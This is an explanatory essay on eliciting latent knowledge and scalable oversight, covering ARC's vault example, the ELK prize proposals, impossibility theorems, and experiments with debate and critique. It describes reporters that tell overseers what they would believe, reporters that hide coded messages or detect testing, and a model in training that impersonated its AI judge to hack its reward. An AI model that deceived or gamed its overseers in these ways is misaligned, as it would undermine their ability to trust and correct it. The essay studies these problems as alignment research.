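Some people want to hurt others to get ahead. A participant in a discussion of ARC's plans worried that an AI might satisfy such desires even though the people who have them would give them up if they understood themselves better. A powerful enough AI could make the results permanent.

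Indirect normativity offers more protection here than a utility function copied from people's present wants. If Anna is ashamed of her envy, she can choose a delegate who has outgrown it. But someone who enjoys having power over others could choose, at every step, a future self who still enjoys it, and the last delegate would approve of it too. Assuming that everyone involved is basically reasonable excludes this case but doesn't solve it.

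Christiano and colleagues describe the procedure for one person but think it would work in much the same way for a firm, a group of friends or a neighbourhood. Other members could then object to a cruel choice. The group would still need a rule for combining its members' choices, though, and a majority might want the same cruel thing.

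## Why is it hard to train a model to answer honestly?

The overseers can reject the photograph plan, or choose a delegate they trust, only if the reporter answers them honestly. No known training method is sure to produce an honest reporter. Developers can reward correct answers to questions they can check, but a reporter that says whatever people would believe earns the same reward as long as people believe the truth. Its answers differ from an honest reporter's only when people are wrong, which is when the overseers most need an honest answer.

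### What counts as an honest answer

There is no agreed definition of what a model knows, so Christiano and colleagues rely on informal tests. Suppose the diamond is gone and the reporter says that it is on the pedestal. They would be fairly sure that the system knew better if all of these things were true:

- The question is plainly about something in the world, and the reporter's answer is very different from the right one.
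- The diamond's position affects things that people can observe, in ways they roughly understand.
- The system understands words like "diamond" and "pedestal" well enough to predict what people would say about imaginary cases.
- Some feature of its computation reliably tracks the diamond's position, and its forecasts are better because of that feature.
- In this particular case, the same feature makes its forecast fit a world without the diamond much better than a world with it. For example, it might correctly predict that a scale by the exit will register a slightly heavier robber.

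They don't offer these tests as a definition, and don't expect to have one until someone solves the problem. They think they can manage without one for now, because the training methods they have examined fail in cases where few people would dispute that the model knew the answer.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal definition that separates honesty from truthfulness. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the model's own best guess. Let *Y* be the thing someone asks about and *o* everything the model observes. The answer *y* is honest if

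Pr_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr_A(*Y* = *y′* | *o*) for every possible answer *y′*

Here Pr_A stands for probabilities according to the model's own picture of the world, which may be mistaken.

Their example is a football referee who has to rely on his linesmen, who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report that a player is offside and he repeats it, his call is honest but untruthful. A referee who overrules a correct report because he wrongly suspects his linesmen of taking bribes is also honest. But a referee who thought the player was onside and called offside to please the crowd would be dishonest, even if the player turned out to be offside.

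The goal of ELK is to get honest answers rather than correct ones, because no training method can make a model report facts it doesn't have. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and correct answers are the same for a sufficiently capable model whose observations determine the answer (Theorem 4.1, under some technical conditions). Rewarding correct answers also encourages honesty when a model is uncertain, because giving its best guess earns the most reward on average. So developers could create the right incentive if they could check every answer, but they can't check answers about plans that fool them.

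The definition covers only a single best guess, so a model that is 51% sure the diamond is safe and one that is 99% sure would both honestly say "yes". The vault's overseers would want the probability as well. Economists know how to pay forecasters so that they report their probabilities honestly. Under a rule called the Brier score, a forecaster who announces a probability *x* gets 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *x*² if it doesn't. Her expected payment is highest when *x* is the probability she really believes.

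Paying a forecaster for accurate predictions works only if the person paying eventually learns what happened and the forecaster wants the money. ELK also has to work after training, when the model is no longer rewarded for each answer. Developers therefore need training to produce a model that keeps answering honestly without a reward.

### Do language models have beliefs to report?

A language model might predict text better by keeping track of which sentences are true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) consider this a serious possibility but leave open whether models actually do it. Some researchers doubt that a model has any beliefs, since all it fundamentally does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a model earns the reward. Evolution selected humans for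 passing on their genes, yet humans track the truth about many things along the way.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling something inside a model a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about facts the model should have learned.
- **Coherence.** It doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence, and it treats a sentence and its negation as opposites.
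- **Uniformity.** It works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on it when producing its output.

Accuracy alone can't show that a method reads a model's beliefs, because researchers can measure accuracy only on settled facts. On those facts, the sentences that are true are also the ones that are "true and easy to check online" or "accepted by scientists", so the method may be detecting one of these other properties instead. In earlier work, the same philosophers found that a method that scored over 80% on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not". Training a reporter raises the same difficulty, because several rules for answering can fit every example people can check.

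The dispute was still open in 2026. Friedl and colleagues note that some theories identify belief with internal representations, others identify it with patterns of behaviour, and none is generally accepted. They represent a model's beliefs as a causal model of its surroundings and take no position on whether it has a mind. ELK doesn't require the dispute to be settled, as long as the predictor uses information about the diamond to forecast the video.

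### Learning from easy questions

The simplest way to train a reporter is to start with questions people can answer. Developers let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything it does. It may tamper with the camera, but only in obvious ways. People answer questions about each episode, and the developers train the reporter to give the same answers. The developers hope it will then answer honestly about plans nobody can follow.

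Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would produce honest answers. The predictor has already worked out what is going on, so the most natural way to answer a question may be to put that into words. Their counterexample is a possible world in which the training produces something else.

In this world, both the predictor and the people reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables connected by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first. Each variable comes with probabilities that describe how it depends on the ones pointing to it. People and the predictor can then do inference, which means setting the observed variables to their observed values and calculating how probable each value of the others is.

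An overseer's net might have variables for where the diamond is, whether the camera works, and what the screen shows. The predictor's net could be far more detailed. Instead of one variable for the diamond's location, it might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

A direct translator starts from the predictor's conclusions. To say where the diamond is, it goes through the points, finds the one that represents the diamond, and checks whether it is inside the vault, in the robber's bag or somewhere else. It then sets the overseer's variable to the result and answers from that.

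A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, enters them in a copy of the overseer's net, and calculates what she would conclude. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 90% chance the diamond will survive the robbery and a 1% chance that somebody has rigged the camera to show a diamond no matter what. If a diamond then appears on screen, she should be 0.9 / 0.901, or about 99.9%, sure that the diamond is still there, and the human simulator reports that figure. A direct translator would report the predictor's own figure, which was 5% for the photograph plan in the earlier example.

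| Situation | In training? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A robber clumsily covers the lens and takes it | Yes | No | No |
| A plan removes it behind a perfect picture | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters give identical answers throughout training, so they get identical scores. The outcome therefore depends on the training algorithm's inductive bias, which is its tendency to settle on one solution over another when both fit the data.

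A real neural network won't reason with one tidy Bayes net, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a method meant for the worst case has to work in this simple case too. They also expect a messy predictor to do something like Bayes net inference at least some of the time, and they see no reason why messiness would make honesty easier to train.

### Mistakes in the labels

If people sometimes get a training question wrong, the human simulator has an advantage over the direct translator. It has learned how people reason, so it reproduces their mistakes and its answers match their labels. The direct translator answers honestly, so it loses marks when the labels are wrong. Suppose people label a million questions and clever tampering fools them in 20. The direct translator would be marked wrong on those 20, and the human simulator on none.

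Developers could reduce this advantage in several ways. They could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better, which would keep arbitrary choices of wording from counting against an honest reporter. They could train a second AI to point out how a label might be mistaken, and drop the question if the person becomes unsure of the label. They could also look for the few examples that have an unusually large effect on what the reporter learns, then recheck or discard them.

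The more strongly training already favours honesty, the less accurate the labels need to be. If 10,000 examples were enough to produce an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. For harder cases, Christiano and colleagues mention rates as low as one in a billion, which they think may be achievable with enough care. They see label errors as a less basic obstacle than inductive bias, because the two reporters would fit even perfect labels equally well.

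### Penalties that might favour the direct translator

One way to break the tie is to add a penalty to the reporter's training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Training then looks for the reporter with the lowest value of

loss + λ × penalty

where the number λ sets how much the penalty counts. If both reporters have the same loss, the one with the smaller penalty wins. A direct translator can even win despite some label errors, as long as its smaller penalty makes up for them. The difficulty is finding a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues tried the following ones and found a counterexample to each.

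| What the penalty targets | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs only definitions of human concepts, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | With a big enough predictor, the definitions take more space than the model of human reasoning |
| Computation time | It can look up what the predictor has already worked out | If the training questions need little human reasoning, simulating a person may be quicker than searching a huge predictor |
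| Dependence on late variables | It can stop before the predictor has worked out the final video | What people will believe may become clear before the truth does |
| Working with many different predictors | It fits only one predictor, while the simulator works with any that produces a video | A simulator can check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Inconsistency across inputs | A simulator may report tampering in one case and miss it in a nearly identical one | A reporter can learn to look consistent to people, and this may take less work than translating |

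The Game of Life, a simulated world of square cells that switch on and off according to three fixed rules, shows how a preference for simple reporters can select the wrong one. Suppose the predictor tracks every cell, while the people in this world see only how many cells are on in each large block and think in terms of seven kinds of object, such as a small one that moves diagonally. A human simulator has to model how people expect these objects to behave, whereas a direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each one. If each object consisted of a million cells, those patterns would be much longer, but people's rules about how the objects move might be hardly any longer than before.

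Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The penalty on late variables favors a direct translator here, because it can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. A human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the screen will rip, because that determines what people believe. But a more careful robber might tamper with the camera first and steal the diamond only if he is sure nobody will find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, it is clear that people will think the diamond is safe, though he may not have decided whether to take it. A reporter that stops at this point and says "safe" answers sooner than an honest one.

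Some of these ideas may still work. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough to make simulating a person slower than translating. A direct translator can reuse the inference the predictor has already done, whereas a human simulator has to reason through the case again. They also thought that combinations of penalties might work where single ones fail. They had first thought the core of the problem was finding any training objective that favours the direct translator. By the end of the report, they thought several of their techniques could do this in the simplest version of the counterexample, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty.

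### Ontology mismatch

Translation can become long and complicated when a model's concepts don't line up with human ones, a problem called ontology mismatch. An earlier example was the model that represented a chair as constantly changing physical fields. A model could also use concepts broader than ours. For example, it might predict a society's behavior from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any one person wants.

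Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messier case, in which a model's internal workings don't resemble human concepts. They recognised some structures in the large language models of 2021, but many were unfamiliar. Most of these models' computation might resemble human thinking in ways nobody has deciphered yet, or part of it might have no short explanation. More capable models could be harder to understand. When such a model uses a human word, it may be unclear whether it is describing its own conclusion or predicting what a person would say.

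Finding the right correspondence between the two sets of concepts is called ontology identification. Christiano and colleagues didn't know whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. Another part of the difficulty concerns predictors that themselves learn. For example, to forecast how a new machine will behave, a predictor might train a small model of the machine as part of its computation. The small model would have latent knowledge too, and the reporter would need a way to extract that knowledge. But the reporter might learn to get answers from the small model by the ordinary training method, which can again produce answers that merely imitate people. Christiano and colleagues set this case aside until they had a better method for the simpler one.

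### What the ELK prize paid for

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest and gave prizes to proposals that handled every counterexample known at the time, even if the judges then found a new one. According to the center's *ELK prize results*, the 32 winning proposals contained useful ideas, but none solved the problem. Most proposals explored approaches the center had already considered.

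The most common winning idea was to reward a reporter if its answers helped a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. A human simulator's answers contain only information that is in the video, so they should help less than a direct translator's. But a dishonest reporter could pass extra information in a code hidden in its choice of words. Some proposals prevented this by allowing only short answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. The reporter could still hide the code in claims that nobody can check against the video, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon or whether someone has tampered with the camera.

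Sam Marks proposed penalizing a reporter if its answers change suddenly between cases in which the predictor's internal states are close together. For example, in a series of robberies, a fake screen might go up in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until in the tenth robbery it goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost the same, and a direct translator would describe them in almost the same way, but a human simulator's answer would switch from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe". However, a predictor might store its conclusions as something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a small change to the internal state and a large change in what it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would have to change suddenly too.

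Abram Demski won a prize for proposing to test a reporter by interfering with the predictor. Developers would alter the predictor's internal state until the reporter changed one answer, run the rest of the predictor's computation again, and check whether the reporter's other answers still made sense. The other answers should make sense if the reporter was translating the predictor's conclusions. But a bad reporter could monitor one part of the predictor for signs of interference, treat any change there as describing an imaginary case, and give the answers a person would find plausible for that case.

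One idea among the honourable mentions was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state even when the video stays the same. A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the video.

Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler or faster than translating. The contest found no method that is safe under this assumption, and it wasn't designed to find out how often the assumption holds in real networks. Some later counterexamples need further pessimistic assumptions. For example, one proposal compresses the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, and the Alignment Research Center wasn't sure that a reporter could do the computation needed to get around this.

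### The impossibility results of 2026

Friedl and colleagues turned the informal counterexamples into theorems. They call a reporter that gives the evaluator's best guess an "evaluation simulator", because the evaluator need not be a person. They call a model "robustly capable" if it acts in the best possible way for a given reward in every situation within some range.

The main example is a model that predicts whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and the model gets a reward whenever its answer matches her label. Later it has to judge code with faults too subtle for her to find.

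Theorem 5.1 covers an engineer who makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the label the model should expect from her differs from the answer it should consider most likely to be true. Suppose, for illustration, that the model can tell a piece of code is faulty, but the engineer misses this kind of fault 80% of the time. Answering "correct" then earns an average reward of 0.8, and answering "faulty" earns 0.2, so every robustly capable model will answer "correct", which is dishonest. If she instead mislabels 10% of all code at random, "faulty" earns 0.9, so random mistakes like these don't reward dishonesty.

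This is a stricter form of the problem of label errors. The theorem applies to a model that gets the most reward possible, so a single kind of learnable mistake in the labels is enough to rule out complete honesty. Real training stops short of maximum reward and may favour some solutions for other reasons. It could therefore still produce an honest reporter, even though that reporter would lose some reward on mislabelled examples.

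In Theorem 5.2, the engineer makes no mistakes in training. The proof compares two goals the model might have learned:

1. Say what is most likely to be true about the code.
2. Say what the engineer will say about it.

While her labels are right, both goals lead to the same answers and the same reward. They lead to different answers in situations outside training where she would be wrong, such as when code has a subtle fault. If the training method doesn't favour one model over another when both do equally well in training, it may produce a model with either goal. Friedl and colleagues describe the bad outcome as goal misgeneralisation, in which a model remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

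The paper's title overstates this result. Theorem 5.2 rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show how likely training is to fail. A method that produced honest models 999 times in 1,000 would be consistent with it. The conclusion also depends heavily on the condition that the method has no preference among equally successful models. Such a method could hardly guarantee anything about situations it never tested. The theorem is still useful because it shows that perfect feedback can't make up for this lack of preference.

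A solution could come from methods that the theorem doesn't cover. Developers could use the model's internals, for example by working out what the model has concluded and rewarding answers that agree. They could also choose a network design or a training penalty that makes honest models more likely, as the penalties on complexity and computation time were meant to do. The theorem doesn't show that any of these methods works.

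The theorems are too optimistic in one respect, because Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the model describe the world with the same set of variables. This assumption leaves out ontology mismatch. The researchers ask what it would mean for a model to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its picture of the world.

### Might honesty generalise by default?

Many people who expect AI alignment to work out in practice think that a reporter trained to answer easy questions honestly will stay honest on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and some of their observations support it. They say that the reporter typically seems to be much less complex than the predictor it reads. The predictor has to work out where the diamond is anyway, so reading off the result could be less work than imitating everything a person might think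 about the video.

Another argument is that a reporter that starts out honest could stay honest. Early in training, the predictor is simple, and direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions about it. As the predictor improves, the reporter needs only a small adjustment at each stage to remain honest. Switching to a human simulator would take a larger change, so training might never make the switch. The Alignment Research Center calls this a common optimistic view among machine-learning researchers, and it gave prizes to proposals to train a series of reporters in this way.

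It replies that a predictor may not improve smoothly. A predictor for the Game of Life could start by tracking individual cells and later learn a separate method that tracks whole moving shapes. At first it might give the new method very little weight, so its forecasts would hardly change. But an honest reporter would need a new set of translations for the new method, however little weight it had. If simulating a person took less space than these translations, training could add a human simulator for the new method and leave the old translator in place.

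Language models learn by predicting what people write, so they already contain much of what a human simulator needs, and a reporter that shares their computation could reuse it. This makes dishonest answers easier to produce in a system built on a language model than the Bayes net example suggests. Christiano and colleagues chose not to base their main counterexample on this reuse, because a reporter might learn to simulate people even if the predictor had never modelled them.

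None of these arguments settles which reporter training would produce, because that depends on how hard translating is compared with simulating in real networks. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a method that works in the worst case exists at perhaps 50%. Honesty by default would be a weaker achievement, but experiments can test for it directly, at least on questions whose answers the experimenters know and the evaluators don't. Such tests would have to cover many kinds of knowledge, because a reporter like the mixed one in the Game of Life example would answer honestly about anything the predictor worked out from cells and imitate human answers about the rest.

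## Could the overseers be brought to know what the model knows?

Developers could try to teach the overseers what the model knows, instead of getting the model to answer honestly. If this worked, training on the overseers' approval would be sound, and developers wouldn't need a reporter. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways of doing this and found a counterexample to each.

They were mainly looking for better training data. If someone knows what happened in a case that would fool an ordinary viewer, developers can use that case to train the reporter, because an honest reporter will answer correctly and a human simulator, which says what the viewer would believe, will not. Better-informed overseers could also judge the vault's plans directly, and most experiments on AI assistance test something closer to this.

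### More sensors and a trusted operator

The vault's owner could install several cameras that watch one another, so that a plan has to fool all of them. Suppose the picture that fooled one camera with probability 0.99 fools two with probability only 0.89. The trap, at 0.95, becomes the highest-scoring plan again. But a wider search might find a plan that fools both cameras almost every time. Christiano and colleagues also think it is dangerous for the owner to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system.

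Developers could also have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then tell the developers what she did. Even if she is no cleverer than the viewers, she has an advantage because she chose the trick. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find, and she exploits one of them. A viewer who checks three at random has only a 3% chance of checking the right one. He will usually conclude that nobody has tampered with the camera, so a reporter that imitates him will get most of these cases wrong.

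The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more thorough viewer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter catches all of the operator's tricks that the predictor has detected, so an honest reporter does no better in training. Later, the vault's AI might corrupt the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no person knows. Even the thorough viewer would find nothing wrong, so the reporter would say that the diamond was safe. The operator can't provide training examples of such tricks, except by accident, because she doesn't know the fact.

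### Help from AI assistants

If people don't know enough about transistors, AI assistants could help them learn. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding, including reading, arguing and running experiments. Assistants could make this much faster, and people could then operate the vault or judge its plans with the best understanding they reached.

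The assistants might mislead people too, and researchers have proposed several ways to make their help trustworthy:

- **Critique.** An assistant points out possible flaws in a plan or an answer, and the overseer checks whether they are real.
- **Debate.** Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.
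- **Amplification.** An overseer splits a question into smaller ones and gives them to assistants. They can split the questions further, until each piece is simple enough for a person to check.

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a plan with 5,000 commands will leave the camera working. One debater says it will. The other points to a single command and claims it will overheat a memory chip. The overseer may have to learn something about memory chips to check this claim, but she doesn't have to follow the rest of the plan.

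An assistant could also tell her that the camera will show a false picture. But if she can't check this, she can rely on it only if developers have already found a way to make the assistant honest. Assistance is therefore an alternative to ELK only if she can check what the assistants tell her.

Christiano and colleagues say that nobody has fully worked out these methods and that they may not be safe. For the sake of argument, though, they assume that the assistants do science well and describe the results as honestly as they can. Even then, they think the methods could require too many resources.

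### What it could cost to explain everything

The vault's AI learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to make its predictions more accurate. An adjustment can help even if nobody understands it. People doing science, by contrast, improve their picture of the world through changes they understand. There is no particular reason to expect the two processes to need the same effort to acquire the same knowledge. Some knowledge might take little effort to learn by gradient descent but a great deal to turn into an explanation.

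Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. They compare a more powerful future version with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does, and find it very plausible that the second would cost significantly more to train. In the future they imagine, the best way to learn about biology might be to train large networks on biological data, and people might understand nothing about these networks except that they predict well.

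Suppose training the vault's AI takes 100 units of computation, and training assistants that could explain everything it knows would take another 1,000. A solution to ELK must add only a little to the original 100 units, say 10. With 10 units, the assistants could teach people only some of what the AI knows. A reporter could then learn to say what these people would believe. Its answers to the training questions would all look correct, but it would miss a plan that relied on something the assistants hadn't taught.

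This argument shows only that explaining everything could cost too much. Christiano and colleagues don't estimate the cost, and accept that someone might be able to show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. If the assistants cost 5 units instead of 1,000, the objection would disappear. The objection also depends on the tight budget. A developer willing to pay eleven times as much could afford the assistants in the example, though its competitors might not be willing to pay that much.

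Some knowledge is probably easier to explain than the argument suggests. If the AI had discovered a deeper theory of physics, for example, Christiano and colleagues think scientists would have an unusually good chance of keeping up with what gradient descent finds. They worry more about useful knowledge that people have no language for.

Overseers also need to know only what affects a plan's score, so the vault's overseers probably don't need a theory of protein folding. But they can't tell in advance which part of the AI's knowledge a harmful plan will use. If they rely on explanations, they may also have to understand how a trick works to see that the diamond is gone. An honest reporter could tell them that it is gone, which is the main reason to hope that ELK would take less work.

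### Imitative generalisation

If gradient descent is good at acquiring knowledge, people might be able to use it to improve their own understanding. Imitative generalisation is a speculative proposal for doing this. It searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them make the best predictions.

Let *z* be a proposed change, such as a new rule about how heat affects memory chips, and let *D* be the videos recorded so far. *P_H*(*D* | *z*) is the probability people would give to those videos if they accepted *z* and had AI help. *P_H*(*z*) is how probable they find *z* itself. The search then looks for the *z* that maximizes

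log *P_H*(*D* | *z*) + log *P_H*(*z*)

The search rewards changes that predict the videos well and penalizes changes that people find far-fetched. Asking people about every candidate would take too long, so a model learns to predict what they would say. Once the search has found a good change, a person uses it to operate the vault and label what happened. She might then catch the transistor trick, even if scientists could not have discovered the rule within the budget.

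The counterexample is ontology mismatch. People need a picture of the world that predicts better than their own and still contains the things they care about, but in the worst case, the picture that predicts best has no place for diamonds or robbers. Someone who adopted it could predict the next frame of the video but couldn't say where the diamond was. In the new picture, the word "diamond" might instead remain but mean something different, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

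Christiano and colleagues don't think this makes the problem hopeless. They imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the code, along with a program that turns it into a video of people walking around. Discovering the code might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years, but working out which parts of it correspond to familiar objects might take only a few years, and the right answer might be obvious once people saw it.

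The researchers want to explain how people would recognise the right answer, whatever picture of the world the search finds. Until someone can do that, developers have to look for a reporter whose answers satisfy people, and a human simulator's answers would satisfy them too.

### Do people judge better with AI help?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people. Each person chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic.

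Some people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, whether or not it was true. The researchers also gave debates to AI judges that were weaker than the debaters on general benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
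|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, with votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Reading a debate made people more accurate, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing. This low starting point may explain part of their improvement, and they still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time. The changes for Claude Sonnet 4 and for people with one adviser were not statistically significant.

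In the debate and group-discussion experiments, people were right more often when they felt sure. Overall, 61.3% of judgments were correct, compared with 75.0% of those made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about a quarter of judgments reached that level, so overseers who acted only on these would reject most plans.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied a task at which the AI was already better than most people, checking the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's AI model Gemini. An AI fact-checker that could search the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People working alone averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote among them reached 80.6%.

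The researchers kept the AI's verdict when it was confident and gave the other 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Across all the sentences, the combined verdicts were right 89.3% of the time, rising to 91.3% when people could also see search results and quotations that the AI had found.

Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict didn't help overall. They did better than unassisted people when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong. Seeing two opposing AI arguments made no clear difference either way. Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because people still had to reach their own verdict.

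By a later round, the people had become better at the task and averaged 82.7% accuracy without help. The quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Dividing the work also helps only if people are better than the AI on the cases it is unsure about, which may not be true with future models.

Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on RLHF with Christiano, described a test of critique at OpenAI in his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024). People put bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and the researchers trained a model to point out such bugs. It missed significantly fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers then asked people to judge whether programs were correct without running them. People with the critic did better on average, but the difference could have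 been chance, and Leike considered the result inconclusive.

Another OpenAI experiment trained a model to write solutions that are easier to check. The researchers trained an "honest prover" to convince a small verifier with correct solutions to school maths problems, and a "sneaky prover" to convince it with wrong ones. They trained the verifier to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the honest prover's work. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people became worse at judging its solutions. But the easier-to-check model solved far fewer problems than it could have.

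### Weaker models as judges

Developers also use AI models as judges, so researchers can measure how a gap in ability affects the value of help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a stronger model answer programming and logic problems and a weaker one judge whether the answers were right. In one condition, the stronger model defended its answer unopposed. In the other, a critic based on the same model could agree or disagree with the answer. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

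| Stronger model | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |

The changes in the last two rows could be chance. (With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points.) In the pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Where debate helped,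 judges mostly became less likely to approve wrong answers, the kind of mistake that leads the vault to choose the photograph.

The judges in this study could see everything they needed to check an answer. Debate also helped in some earlier experiments where debaters could read a story hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues think some of that benefit came from debaters finding the relevant passage for the judge. The vault's AI may have no such passage to show, because its knowledge is spread through a network that nobody can read.

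In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate during training. (RLAIF is like RLHF, but with an AI judge instead of people.) They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write comments that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training it did this almost every time, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

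With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak instead of falling, and the peak was slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the difference. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the models can do.

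Results with AI judges don't always hold for people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that, after a debate, AI judges that imitated people's backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% of claims about COVID-19 correctly, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's judgments more reliably than those of AI models.

Other researchers think models should cooperate instead of trying to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the models reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check.

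### Judging actions

These experiments mostly tested judgments of factual claims, programs and mathematical answers, whereas the vault's overseers have to judge an action before the vault takes it.

*AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judgments of actions, but only after the actions had been carried out. Eleven AI judges assessed recordings of long computer tasks. The researchers paired each recording with closely related instructions, so that a task could look finished even though a requirement had not been met. The judges struggled to notice these failures, and giving them tools didn't consistently help.

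This doesn't show whether AI help would let people foresee what an unfamiliar plan will do. Leike gives the example of asking whether an agent's long series of actions harmed anyone. Researchers can test a program by running it, but they wouldn't want to carry out a plan to find out whether it hurts people. He suggests deliberately adding flaws to records of agents' actions, so that researchers know which version is worse. But it is difficult to make such flaws resemble the ones that models would produce themselves.

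### Would assistance be enough?

Leike is optimistic because he thinks evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. An AI assistant makes evaluation easier still, and the assistant's comments should be easier to evaluate than the original work. He also thinks people only need to align a system that can do alignment research and is perhaps slightly smarter than they are. They could then use that system's work to align its successors. If he is right, overseers don't have to understand everything a vastly superhuman model knows.

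Christiano and colleagues chose their worst-case standard mainly because they feared such methods would soon fail as models improved. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that is consistent with this worry. It tested several ways for weaker models to oversee stronger ones, and all succeeded less often as the stronger model improved. Evaluation isn't always easier than invention, either. Someone watching the vault's screen may need as much knowledge to recognise a new kind of tampering as to invent it.

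The experiments give some support to the modest version of Leike's plan. Help often improves judgments when the judge can check the evidence, although the gains are uneven and some kinds of help mislead people. Even the best combination in Jain and colleagues' study was wrong about nearly one sentence in eleven, which may be good enough for rating individual answers but not for searching through millions of plans.

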